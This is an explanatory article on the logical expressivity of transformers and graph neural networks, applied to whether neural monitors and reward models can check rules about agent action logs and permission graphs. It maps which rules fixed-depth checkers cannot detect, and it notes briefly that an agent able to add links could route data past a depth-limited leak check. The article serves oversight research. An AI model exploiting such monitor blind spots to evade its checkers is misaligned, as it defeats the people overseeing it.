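# What the logic of neural networks says about specifying and monitoring objectives

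## Rules, checkers and the logics used to classify them

Expressivity theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies which functions a neural network design can compute, regardless of its training data. In the past decade, much of this work has used mathematical logic. Researchers take a class of networks, such as transformers (the design behind large language models), and a formal language for writing conditions, and prove that the networks can answer exactly the yes-or-no questions that the language can express.

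Such theorems matter to anyone who uses one neural network to judge another AI system's behaviour. Developers do this during training, to score an agent's conduct, and afterwards, to scan the agent's log for forbidden actions. If the judging network cannot compute the condition they care about, more training data will not make its verdicts right in every case.

### Traces, rules and checkers

A trace is a finite sequence of events, such as the log of an agent's actions. The events come from a fixed list that includes payment, approval and toggle. Real systems emit text or sensor readings, so a labelling function has to turn the raw data into the basic true-or-false statements ("this entry is a payment") that a rule refers to. The theorems take the labelling function's output as given. If it misses a disguised payment, even a flawless checker will check the wrong trace.

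A rule, or specification, is a condition that each trace or graph either meets or fails. Mathematically, a rule about traces is the set of traces that meet it, which theorists call a language.

A checker is any network or program that reads a trace or graph and returns a verdict or a score. Monitors and reward models are both checkers. A monitor reads events as they happen and reports violations. A reward model is a trained network whose score replaces the intended objective during training, which pushes the agent toward whatever scores well. Some checkers do not use a neural network. For example, a reward machine is a finite automaton (a device with a fixed number of states) that reads labelled events one at a time and gives a reward according to its state.

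One theory can cover monitors and reward models because both are functions on traces. A reward model maps a trace to a number, and comparing the number with a threshold gives a verdict. A monitor maps the trace so far to a verdict after each new event. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) treats a transformer as a function from strings to a single output symbol and studies the set of strings that lead to each symbol. If one of the symbols means "violation", the strings that lead to it are the ones the network actually forbids. Reducing a score to yes or no loses information, since a reward model can give the right verdicts and still rank traces badly. But a design that cannot produce the right verdicts also cannot produce scores that a threshold would turn into those verdicts, so the impossibility results for verdicts also apply to scores.

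They also apply, with a caveat, to a network that must itself obey a rule. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, describes a definition of generation that fixes a small probability ε and counts a trace as generated if every event in it had at least that probability given the events before it. The survey covers work by Yao and colleagues, who showed that any such generator can be converted into a checker for the set of traces it generates. Producing all and only the compliant traces is therefore no easier, in principle, than recognizing them. The caveat is that an agent can obey a rule without producing every trace the rule permits. For example, it can obey a rule that restricts payments by never making any.

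### Six example rules

Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle its invoices and access rights. Six rules, some more natural than others, will serve as test cases for every architecture.

- The order rule: no payment occurs before some approval has occurred. A single early approval covers every later payment.
- The last-setting rule: a restricted action occurs only if the most recent permission setting was "granted". An administrator may grant and revoke as often as they like, and only the latest setting counts.
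- The budget rule: at every point there have been at most as many payments as approvals.
- The even-toggle rule: a switch has been toggled an even number of times by the end, which leaves it where it started.
- The key-swap rule: five people swap five keys in pairs, and the master key must end with its first holder.
- The leak-path rule: a permission graph contains no path from a secret store to a public channel. The nodes are stores, programs and channels, and an arrow runs wherever data may flow.

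An undergraduate could write a short program for any of these. They differ in the kind of information a program must keep track of, and logic and circuit theory offer two ways to measure that.

### The rules as formulas

First-order logic describes a trace through statements about its positions. The trace "approve, pay, approve" becomes the positions 1, 2 and 3 with their order, plus the information that Approve holds at 1 and 3 and Pay at 2. Formulas combine such facts with "and" (∧), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→), "for every position x" (∀x) and "for some position x" (∃x). The order rule comes out as

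∀x (Pay(x) → ∃y (y < x ∧ Approve(y)))

and the last-setting rule, with "restricted action" shortened to Act, as

∀x (Act(x) → ∃y (y < x ∧ Grant(y) ∧ ∀z ((y < z ∧ z < x) → ¬Revoke(z)))).

In words: every restricted action has a grant somewhere before it, with no revocation in between.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses conditions like these without variables. Each LTL formula is true or false at a given position, and operators such as "previously", "since" and "until" let it refer to other positions. "A since B" holds at a position if B held at some earlier position and A has held at every position in between. The last-setting rule can then be written as Act → (¬Revoke since Grant), which must hold at every position in the trace.

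The past-only fragment of LTL has a single temporal operator, P, meaning "at some earlier point". It can express the order rule by requiring ¬P(Pay ∧ ¬P Approve) to hold at an end marker placed after the last event. However, it cannot express the last-setting rule. P Grant is true if a grant ever occurred, even if a revocation followed it. Nesting more copies of P tracks a few more changes of setting, but the administrator can always change the setting more times than a given formula has operators.

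Kamp proved in 1968 that LTL and first-order logic define the same sets of traces. In 1971, McNaughton and Papert identified these sets as the star-free languages, which regular expressions can describe using union, concatenation and complement but no unlimited repetition operator. Star-free languages can express order but not counting modulo a number, so the even-toggle rule is not star-free, even though a two-state automaton checks it.

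The budget rule needs another kind of counting. First-order logic with counting adds quantifiers of the form ∃≥k x, "at least k positions x satisfy this", for a fixed number k. On its own this adds convenience and no power. As Schwarzentruber (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks*, shows, "at least three approvals" unfolds into ordinary first-order logic: there are x₁, x₂ and x₃, all different, and each is an approval. A fixed k is no help with the budget rule, where the number of approvals that matters grows with the trace. That takes a comparison of two counts:

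for every x, #{y ≤ x : Pay(y)} ≤ #{y ≤ x : Approve(y)}.

Richer logics allow this. Some let the k in the quantifier be a variable, and others add a majority quantifier, "at least half of the positions satisfy this". In Schwarzentruber's notes, "FOC" means the version with fixed k, but in the survey by Strobl and colleagues it means the much stronger version with a variable k.

C-RASP is a small programming language that theorists use as a model of some transformers. It can combine information from different positions only by counting how many earlier positions satisfy a condition. A program for the budget rule counts the payments and the approvals so far, marks each position where payments outnumber approvals, and accepts if the final count of marks is zero.

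On a graph, variables stand for nodes and E(x, y) means that an arrow runs from x to y. "Node x is a secret store from which data can reach a public channel in two steps" becomes

Secret(x) ∧ ∃y (E(x, y) ∧ ∃x (E(y, x) ∧ Public(x))).

The formula uses x twice, for two different nodes. After the inner ∃x, it can no longer refer to the original store, but it doesn't need to. By alternating two variables this way, a formula can follow a path of any fixed length. The fragment C² is first-order logic with counting, restricted to two variables. In C², the quantifier ∃≥k is more than shorthand, because writing "at least three" without it took three variables.

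Graded modal logic is a fragment of C². Its formulas are evaluated at a node and can describe only that node and those reachable from it along arrows. The formula ◇≥k φ holds at a node if at least k of its successors satisfy φ. Schwarzentruber translates ◇≥k φ at x into C² as ∃≥k y (E(x, y) ∧ φ(y)). C² can also describe nodes that no chain of arrows reaches from the starting node, so it can express "the graph contains at least ten public channels", which graded modal logic cannot. Even full first-order logic cannot express the leak-path rule, because the number of quantifiers in a formula limits how far it can follow a path, and a leak may be longer.

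### Circuits

Circuit classes sort the same rules by how much work can happen in parallel. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free arrangement of gates that turns n input bits into one output bit. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Each circuit handles only one input length, so a class such as AC⁰ consists of circuit families, with one circuit for each n and circuit size growing at most polynomially in n.

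AC⁰ circuits have constant depth and use AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs. The order rule is a typical member of this class. Replacing "for every x" in its formula with one large AND over all positions, and "for some y" with large ORs, gives a circuit whose depth doesn't depend on the length of the trace. Every first-order formula on traces can be converted this way.

TC⁰ adds majority gates, which output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1. The typical problem is majority, which asks whether a string has more 1s than 0s. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ cannot solve it. The budget rule is at least as hard, because a budget checker could be used to solve majority. Given any sequence of n approvals and payments, we can add n approvals before it and n payments after it. This padding keeps the balance from going negative before the end, so the longer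 trace meets the budget rule exactly when payments do not outnumber approvals in the original. The even-toggle rule (parity, in the literature) is also in TC⁰ and outside AC⁰. Majority gates can test whether exactly k toggles occurred, and an OR of these tests over all even k determines whether the number of toggles is even.

NC¹ allows depth proportional to the logarithm of n, with gates that take at most two inputs. A typical problem in NC¹ is to compose a long list of rearrangements of five items and decide whether every item ends up where it began. Logarithmic depth is enough because neighbouring rearrangements can be combined in pairs, then the results combined in pairs, and so on, which reduces 1,024 rearrangements to one in ten rounds. The same method works for any finite automaton, so NC¹ contains every regular language. Barrington proved in 1989 that the five-item problem is complete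 for NC¹, which means that a TC⁰ solution to it would put all of NC¹ inside TC⁰. The key-swap rule is also as hard as anything in NC¹ for a computation of fixed depth, because any rearrangement of five items breaks down into at most four pairwise swaps, and everything is back in place exactly when each of the five keys, treated in turn as the master key, has returned to its first holder. An automaton can still check the rule with only five states, one for each possible holder of the master key.

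The known inclusions are

AC⁰ ⊊ TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹ ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P,

where L and NL stand for logarithmic memory (without and with nondeterministic guessing), P stands for polynomial time, and the circuit families satisfy the uniformity condition explained further on. The leak-path rule is complete for NL, and would drop to L if every arrow ran both ways.

Only the first of these inclusions has been proved strict. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey from August, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) list even whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question, which a proof that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ would have settled. The burst of machine-made mathematics later that year does not seem to have changed this. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue dated 7 October, contains 40 families of results in theoretical computer science, none with a title that indicates such a separation. In November Anthropic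 posted a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, but Lance Fortnow judged in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. A claim that some TC⁰ device cannot check the key-swap rule therefore needs the proviso "unless TC⁰ equals NC¹", though most complexity theorists believe the two differ.

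Uniform AC⁰ circuits recognize exactly the languages definable in first-order logic with one extra predicate for reading the binary digits of a position number. Adding majority quantifiers to this logic gives uniform TC⁰.

### How the networks compute

A transformer first turns each event into a vector of d numbers, usually adding a second vector that encodes the event's position. A fixed number of layers then updates all the vectors. In each layer, position i compares itself with every position j through a score sᵢⱼ, the scaled dot product of a "query" vector from i and a "key" vector from j. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

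αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ),

and position i receives the average, with these weights, of "value" vectors from all positions. This step is attention, and it is the only one in which information moves between positions. A small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. After the last layer the transformer takes the vector v at the final position and computes w · v + b from learned numbers w and b. A reward model reports that number. A monitor reports whether it is above zero.

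A single pass is one run through the network's layers from input to output. The number of layers does not grow with the trace, so a single pass has constant depth, which makes AC⁰ and TC⁰ natural comparisons. A language model can also use chain of thought, writing intermediate text and reading it back before answering, and each symbol it writes requires another pass. Recurrent networks read one event at a time and update a running state, so their number of sequential steps grows with the trace.

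A graph network keeps a vector for every node. In each layer, node u computes its new vector as

α(A · own vector + B · sum of the neighbours' vectors + b),

where the layer's matrices A and B and its vector b come from training and α is a simple function such as max(0, x), which acts on each entry separately. Some versions add a term for the sum over all nodes in the graph, a global readout. After the last layer a linear test like the transformer's gives a yes or no, for one node or for the whole graph. With L layers and no readout, a node's final vector depends only on nodes within L steps.

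### What a characterization asserts

A characterization is a theorem that a class of networks can check exactly the rules that a logic can express. Its first half, the upper bound, states that every network in the class has an equivalent formula, so no network in the class can check a rule that the logic cannot express. The second half, the lower bound, states that every formula has an equivalent network. For example, if LTL is an upper bound for a class, no network in that class can check the even-toggle rule. Whether any can check the last-setting rule remains open until someone proves a matching lower bound. Many published results give only one half, and often the two halves use different logics, which leaves open whether the networks can check rules that only the upper-bound logic can express. A lower bound guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them.

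"Decide" here means being right on every input of every length. The theorems are uniform, meaning that one fixed network or formula must handle all these inputs. Strobl and colleagues defend this requirement even though real models have a maximum input length. They argue that a fixed maximum would make every language finite and erase most of the distinctions between classes, that the maximum keeps growing in practice, and that some of the predicted failures already appear in experiments on strings of 50 symbols or fewer. The practical counterpart of uniformity is length generalization, which means staying correct on traces longer than any seen in training.

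Each theorem holds for an idealized network, and the result can depend on the idealization, most clearly on the numerical precision it assumes. If a transformer spreads its attention evenly over a trace of n events, each weight is 1/n, which rounds to zero at eight binary places once n passes 512. Theorists therefore often allow a number of bits proportional to log n, about as many as it takes to write down n. In the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, this change alone raises the upper bound for softmax transformers from AC⁰ to TC⁰.

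The attention function also matters. Given scores of 3, 1 and 3, softmax produces weights of about 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. Average-hard attention, a common simplification, splits the weight evenly between the tied winners, while unique hard attention gives all the weight to one of them, such as the leftmost. Results about hard attention are easier to prove, but real models use softmax.

Masking restricts which positions each position may attend to. In most language models, a position may attend only to itself and earlier positions. Strict masking also excludes the position itself, which lets some classes of transformers check rules they otherwise could not. Both masking and the added position vectors can provide information about position. Without either, a transformer gives the same verdict on every reordering of a trace, as Lin and Barcelo point out.

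Uniformity comes in degrees. Some constructions let the position vectors depend on the total length n. Others let the weights, or even the number of weights, depend on n, which in practice would mean training a new network for each maximum length. Circuit families need a similar restriction, usually that a very simple procedure can produce the circuit for length n. Without any restriction, a family can have the right answer for each length built in, so constant-depth circuits can "solve" even some undecidable problems.

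Strobl and colleagues describe a case in which these details produced an apparent contradiction. Hahn proved in 2020 that softmax transformers cannot generate a certain language, and two years later Chiang and Cholak built transformers that recognize it. Both results are correct. Hahn assumed that no component of the network reacts too sharply to small changes in its input, and that the network's predictions become essentially perfect as strings grow. One of Chiang and Cholak's constructions satisfies the first assumption, but its predictions have low confidence. The other can reach any desired level of confidence, but only if a stabilizing constant in the normalization step is exactly zero, and the constant is above zero in every implementation Strobl and colleagues knew of.

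## Graph neural networks and rules about relations

Only one of the six example rules, the leak-path rule, concerns a graph. Many other oversight questions also concern graphs, such as which agent may delegate to which, or who can message whom. A graph network takes a graph with any number of nodes directly as input, and its output does not depend on the order in which the nodes are listed.

### What message passing can tell apart

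The matrix formula given earlier, which works with sums, is a common special case of a more general scheme. Starting from a vector x₀(v) that encodes node v's labels, such as Secret, Public or Audited, layer i computes

xᵢ(v) = COM( xᵢ₋₁(v), AGG{{xᵢ₋₁(u) : u is a neighbour of v}}, READ{{xᵢ₋₁(u) : u is any node}} ).

The double braces denote a multiset, an unordered collection that can contain repeats. AGG (aggregate) usually takes the sum or maximum of the neighbours' vectors, READ is the optional global readout, and COM (combine) merges the results with the node's own vector.

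If two nodes have the same vector and their neighbours have the same multiset of vectors, a layer without a readout must give both nodes the same new vector, because COM receives the same inputs. Colour refinement, also called the Weisfeiler-Leman test, is an algorithm based on this observation. It first colours each node by its label, then in every round gives each node a new colour that records the node's old colour and the multiset of its neighbours' old colours. This step loses no information, whereas AGG and COM may discard some. Schwarzentruber proves by induction on the rounds that if two nodes have the same colour after t rounds, every network without a readout gives them the same vector after t layers. A readout does not help distinguish the nodes if their two graphs contain equally many nodes of each colour, since READ then returns the same value for both.

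This limit is weak on most graphs. Colour refinement separates any two trees that differ in structure, and the chance that it fails on two random graphs goes to zero as they grow. But it fails on regular graphs, where all nodes have the same label and the same number of neighbours, so no colour ever splits. For example, it cannot tell two separate triangles from one ring of six, because every node in both graphs has two neighbours of its own colour. So no network of this kind, at any depth, can check whether three agents can all message one another. Permission graphs that an administrator has created from a template may well contain such regularities.

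### The 2020 theorem and how a formula becomes a network

Colour refinement determines which pairs of nodes some network can separate, but not which rules a single fixed network can check on graphs of every size. Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020) addressed the second question in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* for node properties that first-order logic can define. Of these properties, networks without readout can check exactly those that graded modal logic can express. Networks with readout can check at least all those expressible in C².

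The constructive half works by giving each subformula its own entry in every node's vector. The entry should become 1 at the nodes where the subformula holds and 0 elsewhere. With σ(z) = min(max(0, z), 1), the updates are

- for φ ∧ ψ: σ(own entry for φ + own entry for ψ − 1)
- for ¬φ: σ(1 − own entry for φ)
- for ◇≥N φ: σ(sum of the neighbours' entries for φ − N + 1)

The violation "an unaudited program has links to at least two secret stores" can be written as ◇≥2 Secret ∧ ¬Audited. For an unaudited program with three such links, the first layer computes σ(3 − 1) = 1 for the left half of the formula and σ(1 − 0) = 1 for the right half. The second layer computes σ(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, which signals an alarm. With only one link, the left half is σ(1 − 1) = 0, so the alarm stays at 0. All layers use the same weights, and the number of layers depends only on the formula. The general proof allows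 one layer per subformula.

The other half of the theorem is that a network without readout can express no first-order property outside graded modal logic. By a result of the logician Martin Otto, for any first-order property outside that logic there are two nodes that differ in the property but that colour refinement never separates. No such network can separate them either, whatever its choice of AGG and COM.

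Distance prevents a network with L layers from expressing some simple conditions, such as "this agent holds a signing key, and the graph contains an auditor". If the last agent in a chain of L + 2 key-holding agents with no auditor becomes one, the condition becomes true at the first agent. But information about the last agent cannot travel the L + 1 steps to the first in L layers, so the network's output for the first agent stays the same. Adding one readout fixes this. A readout also lets the network count the nodes that are not neighbours, by subtracting the neighbours' total and the node's own entry from the total for the graph. With this count, the same compilation covers all of C².

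Barceló and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on 5,000 synthetic graphs, with a condition much like the one about the auditor. A single-layer network with readout classified every node correctly, even in test graphs larger than any in training. On line graphs, a seven-layer network without readout got only 89 per cent of the training nodes right, and answering "no" everywhere would have scored about 80 per cent. But networks did not always learn a condition they could express. On a condition from C² that nested three counts of non-neighbours, the best network with readout got about 82 per cent of the training nodes right, and adding layers did not improve this significantly.

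### Sums and caps

The restriction to first-order properties matters because networks that use sums can express more. For example, a single layer can compute σ(number of secret stores − number of auditors) over a node's neighbours, which is 1 exactly when the stores outnumber the auditors. Like the budget rule, this compares two counts, which no first-order formula can do. Schwarzentruber describes a modal logic that allows linear inequalities between counts, and translates networks that use σ into it and back.

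Barceló and colleagues left open whether networks with readout can express any first-order property that C² cannot. *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2025) proves that they can. The example is a strict linear order, such as a chain of command in which exactly one of any two agents outranks the other, and an agent who outranks another also outranks everyone below that agent. Three layers can check this. The first gives each node the number 10ⁿ, where n is its number of incoming arrows. With four agents in a proper chain, these numbers are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The second layer adds up the numbers at the sources of each node's incoming arrows, which gives 0, 1, 11 and 111. The final readout accepts if all the powers of ten are different and each node with 10ⁿ has a sum consisting of n ones.

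A C² formula cannot do the same, because it has a fixed depth and can count only up to a fixed number. In a long enough chain, it can distinguish agents near the top or bottom but not those in the middle. Reversing one arrow between two agents two ranks apart in the middle creates a circle of three but does not change the formula's answer. However, the network's advantage depends on exact arithmetic. For 100 agents, the first layer needs numbers as large as 10⁹⁹, so real hardware would soon fail to reproduce this construction as the number of agents grows.

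If networks exceed the named logics because they can count without limit, limiting the count should keep them within those logics. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga, 2026) treats a vector that occurs more than k times in a multiset as occurring k times. Maximum aggregation is the case k = 1. The paper establishes six exact matches between bounded networks and fragments of first-order logic, without the proviso "among first-order properties".

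| What each layer pools | Repeats ignored (k = 1) | Repeats capped at some k |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Modal logic | Graded modal logic |
| Neighbours and all nodes | Modal logic plus "some node satisfies φ" | Graded modal logic plus "at least k nodes satisfy φ" |
| Neighbours and, separately, non-neighbours | Two-variable first-order logic | C² |

The last row needs a separate pool because subtraction no longer works. If both pools stop counting at 3, a node with five neighbours looks the same in a graph of nine identical nodes as in one of ten, though it has one more non-neighbour in the second. The proofs rely on a capped network producing only finitely many different vectors across all graphs. A finite formula can therefore list the cases the network accepts, though it may be far too large to write down. For two labels and a cap of 1, the general bound on the number of vectors grows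 from 4 to 64 after one layer and to more than 10²¹ after two.

An overseer might require that adding nodes, links or labels to the graph never silences an alarm. This requirement also limits networks without readout to a small logic. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, 2026) shows that any such network meeting the requirement is equivalent to a graded modal formula without negation, whatever functions it uses internally, and to a network with only non-negative weights. The rule "has links to at least two secret stores" meets the requirement, but "has more secret stores than auditors" does not, because adding auditors can turn the alarm off.

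### The leak-path rule on rings

In one graph, twelve nodes form a ring, and data can flow both ways along every link. One node is a secret store, the node opposite is a public channel, and the other ten are ordinary programs. A path of six steps leads from the store to the channel, so the graph breaks the leak-path rule. A second graph has two separate rings of six, one containing the store and the other the channel. No path leads from the store to the channel, so this graph meets the rule.

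The following table sorts the nodes of both graphs by what lies within two steps of them, which is as far as two layers reach.

| Within two steps, the node has | Ring of twelve | Two rings of six |
|---|---|---|
| the store, at distance 0 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 / 2 |
| neither store nor channel | 2 | 1 + 1 |
| the channel, at distance 2 / 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 / 1 |

The two graphs contain the same number of nodes of each kind before the first layer, after the first and after the second. Every readout therefore returns the same value for both, so a two-layer network must classify both graphs the same way, whatever its weights, and get one of them wrong.

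A third layer separates the large ring from the two small ones. The nodes halfway between the two marks in the large ring have the store three steps away on one side and the channel three steps away on the other. In each small ring, the node opposite the mark has the same mark on both sides. A readout can detect this difference, but the problem returns in larger rings. If the marks in the large ring are m steps apart and the two small rings have m nodes each, L layers with a readout cannot separate them whenever m is at least 2L + 1. Rings with n nodes in total therefore require at least n/4 layers, which is 300 layers for 1,200 nodes. Without a readout, the verdict at the store requires n/2 layers, because information from the channel has to travel n/2 steps to reach it. Unlike the claims about TC⁰ and NC¹, this result does not depend on any unproved assumption about circuits.

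It also matters that the two marks differ. Suppose both marked nodes are agents with signing keys, and the rule forbids any connection between two such agents. Walking six steps from a key-holder in either direction leads to another key-holder in the large ring, but back to the same one in a small ring. Colour refinement cannot distinguish these cases in any number of rounds, so adding layers will not help.

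### Repeating a layer until nothing changes

A recurrent graph network applies one layer again and again, so its depth can grow with the graph. For the leak-path rule, let each node keep a number r that starts at 1 for public channels and at 0 for everything else, and update it by

r(v) ← min(1, r(v) + sum of r(u) over the nodes u that v's arrows lead to).

After k rounds, r is 1 at exactly the nodes from which data can reach a public channel in at most k steps. The store's number changes to 1 in the sixth round in the ring of twelve, but stays at 0 forever in the two rings of six.

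The graded μ-calculus fits such networks because it adds recursive definitions to graded modal logic. The formula μX.(Public ∨ ◇X) stands for the smallest set X that contains every public channel and every node with an arrow into X. One can compute it as the network does, by starting with the empty set and adding nodes until nothing changes. A second operator, ν, gives the largest set that satisfies a definition, so νX.◇X holds at the nodes from which one can follow arrows forever. In a finite delegation graph, a task at such a node could reach a cycle of agents and go round forever.

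The difficult part is determining when to stop, because a node has no direct information about whether numbers are still changing elsewhere, and without a readout the network has no count of its nodes. In *Halting Recurrent GNNs and the Graded μ-Calculus*, Bollen, Van den Bussche and colleagues (2025) add a halting signal to each node and stop the run in the first round in which all signals are on. For the leak-path rule, a node's signal could simply be on whenever its number did not change in that round. Formulas that nest one repetition inside another need more care, because the outer repetition may use an inner result that is not yet final. For every formula of the graded μ-calculus, Bollen and colleagues construct a network with ordinary sums and ReLU units (which compute max(0, z)) that halts on every graph after a polynomial number of rounds and is then correct. The converse, that within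 a broad class of logical properties such networks can express only those definable in the graded μ-calculus, is known only conditionally.

Earlier designs had no such guarantee. In one by Pflueger and colleagues, a node is accepted if its verdict eventually settles on "yes", but there is no apparent way to test whether it has settled. In another by Ahvonen and colleagues, a node is accepted as soon as it reaches one of a specified set of vectors, so a rejection is never final. A leak detector of this second kind could report a leak but could never confirm that a graph has none.

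Some networks don't need a halting signal. *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Set-Based Aggregation* (Bonet, 2026) studies recurrent networks that ignore repeats among neighbours and settle on their own, and it gives sufficient conditions for settling that can be checked from the weights. One class of these networks can express exactly the Boolean combinations of two kinds of statement: "some path leads to a node satisfying φ" and "every reachable node satisfies φ". These combinations include the leak-path rule but not νX.◇X, so networks in this class cannot detect circular delegation, which Bollen's halting networks can detect.

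### Identifiers and larger patterns

Adding recurrence does not remove the colour-refinement limit. Bollen and colleagues prove this for their own networks, which therefore still cannot detect the three agents who can all message one another, or the connection between two key-holders. *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks* (Luo and Virtema, 2026) studies one remedy, which is to pool over all copies of a small pattern around a node instead of over its neighbours. With a triangle as the pattern, a network can find three mutually connected agents in one layer.

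Real permission graphs also have account names or other unique identifiers, which colour refinement ignores. A checker may use them, but its verdict on a rule about structure must stay the same if someone renames all the accounts. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under this condition, fixed-depth networks with sum aggregation and no restriction on COM can check exactly the properties that depend only on a node's surroundings up to some fixed distance. With identifiers, these networks can therefore check for the triangle, but they still can't check the leak-path rule.

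The result changes if COM is an ordinary ReLU network and the score must be at least 1 for "yes" and at most 0 for "no". Identifiers then add nothing. The verdicts must stay the same whichever identifiers are chosen, including identifiers closer and closer to zero. Because the network is continuous, its scores approach those it would give if every identifier were exactly zero, and the gap between "yes" and "no" remains. A network that never received identifiers could therefore do the same job. Developers who rely on account names to get past the colour-refinement limit would need step-like functions or scores that come arbitrarily close to the threshold.

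### Which permission and multi-agent rules fit

The table applies these results to conditions that an overseer might want to flag.

| Condition at a node | Fixed depth, no readout | Fixed depth, with readout | What else would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaudited, with links to two or more secret stores | Yes | Yes | |
| More secret stores than auditors among its neighbours | Yes, with sums | Yes, with sums | |
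| Holds a signing key while the graph contains no auditor | No | Yes | |
| Belongs to a group that authority ranks in a single line | No | Yes, in exact arithmetic | |
| Secret store with a path of any length to a public channel | No | No | Recurrence |
| Can pass a task into a circle of delegation | No | No | Recurrence with a halting signal |
| One of three agents who can all message one another | No | No | Triangle patterns, or identifiers with step-like functions |
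| Key-holder with a connection to another key-holder | No | No | Recurrence together with identifiers |

In the last case, each node could store the smallest identifier that has reached it. Two agents are connected exactly when they end up with the same identifier.

A network of fixed depth can still check a weaker version of the leak-path rule. With L layers, it can find every leak of at most L steps, because "a public channel lies within L steps" can be written in graded modal logic. If the company's access policy guarantees that data never passes through more than eight links, eight layers are enough to check the full rule. Something other than the network has to provide that guarantee, and an agent that can create new links can break it by routing data through a ninth link.

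## Transformers without counting and rules about the order of events

The other five example rules concern traces, and the network that checks a trace today is usually a transformer. Two of the five, the order rule and the last-setting rule, depend only on the order of events. Whether a transformer can check these two depends on whether its attention can pick out the most recent event of a given kind.

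### Heads that read one position

A layer can run several copies of the attention step, called heads, side by side, each with its own weights. Under unique hard attention, a head reads only the highest-scoring position, with ties going to the leftmost or the rightmost depending on the design. The masking here is strict, so a head can choose only among positions before the current one.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) proved in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* that transformers with hard attention, strict masking and no position vectors can check exactly the rules that LTL can express. These transformers can therefore check the order rule and the last-setting rule, but not the even-toggle rule.

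Real transformers use softmax, but Yang and colleagues give two reasons why hard attention is still a useful model. Trained transformers often concentrate their attention on very few positions. Researchers have also designed softmax transformers that compute parity, but training does not produce them in practice. Hard attention cannot compute parity, so it is more realistic in that respect.

### How a head computes "since"

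The translation from formulas to networks follows the same plan as for graph networks, with one entry per subformula in every position's vector. The feed-forward network computes "and" and "not", which leaves only "A since B" to translate.

Evaluating "A since B" at position i only requires finding the latest earlier position where B holds or A fails. If B holds there, A has held at every position in between, so the formula is true. Otherwise, A fails there and B has not held since, so the formula is false. One attention head can do this by giving a score of 1 to positions where B holds or A fails and 0 to all others, selecting the rightmost position with the highest score, and copying the entry for B from it. If no earlier position scores 1, B is 0 at all of them, so the head copies a 0.

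For the last-setting rule, A is ¬Revoke and B is Grant, so exactly the grants and revocations score 1. The table shows a short trace in which the second restricted action ("act") breaks the rule.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | grant | act | revoke | log in | act | end marker |
| Score | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position the head selects | none | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
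| ¬Revoke since Grant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act without permission | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Some earlier act without permission | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first layer computes the fourth and fifth rows. In the second layer, another head checks for an earlier position with a 1 in the fifth row, and the output at the end marker is the checker's result. Two layers are enough for traces of any length.

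LTL also has the forward-looking operator "until", which would require heads that attend to later positions. Such heads are unnecessary because, as Gabbay, Pnueli and colleagues proved in 1980, "since" alone can express every LTL rule when the verdict is read at the end. Yang and colleagues show that each additional layer lets these transformers express more rules. For example, an alarm for k failed log-ins with no successful log-in between them requires k layers.

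### From a network back to a formula

The converse, that these networks can check nothing outside LTL, holds because they can produce only a limited number of different vectors, as with capped graph networks. With six types of event and no position vectors, only six different vectors enter the first layer. With one head per layer, a position's new vector depends on its own old vector and at most one other, so however long the trace is, there are at most 6 × 7 = 42 different vectors after the first layer and 42 × 43 = 1,806 after the second.

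A formula can therefore cover every case. For each vector at the current position and each possible score s, LTL can express that some earlier position has score s and none has a higher one. The formula "(score is not s) since (score is s and the vector is v)" is then true when the latest position with that score has vector v. Joining the cases with "or" describes one layer, and repeating this for each layer gives a formula for the whole network.

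Position vectors that take only finitely many values extend the logic in a predictable way. For example, sine waves with rational frequencies add predicates such as "this position is a multiple of three". But as Lin and Barcelo recount, hard-attention transformers stay within AC⁰ whatever position vectors they use, so they cannot do real counting and cannot express the budget rule or the even-toggle rule.

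Standard transformers also let a position attend to itself. Under hard attention, the rules they can no longer express as a result are exactly those whose verdict can change when an event is immediately repeated, such as "the trace contains two approvals in a row". They can still express the order rule and the last-setting rule, because immediate repetition never changes the verdict of either.

### Which way ties go

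The head in the table works because it breaks ties by choosing the rightmost position. *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) shows that if all heads choose the leftmost position instead, masked hard-attention transformers can check only what the past-only fragment of LTL can express. Rightmost heads can imitate leftmost ones by first marking every match that has an earlier match and then finding the unmarked one. Leftmost heads cannot imitate rightmost ones. They can find the first grant in a trace, but they cannot read the event immediately before the current one.

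Lin and Barcelo define hard attention as breaking ties to the left, then state that transformers using it match full first-order logic. That match does not hold under their definition when later positions are masked.

### Softmax attention and rounding

Softmax needs no tie-breaking convention, because positions with equal scores get equal weight. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) analyses softmax transformers that store every number in a fixed number of bits, use strict masking and have no position vectors. These transformers, too, can check all the rules in the past-only fragment, whose only temporal operator is P, and no others.

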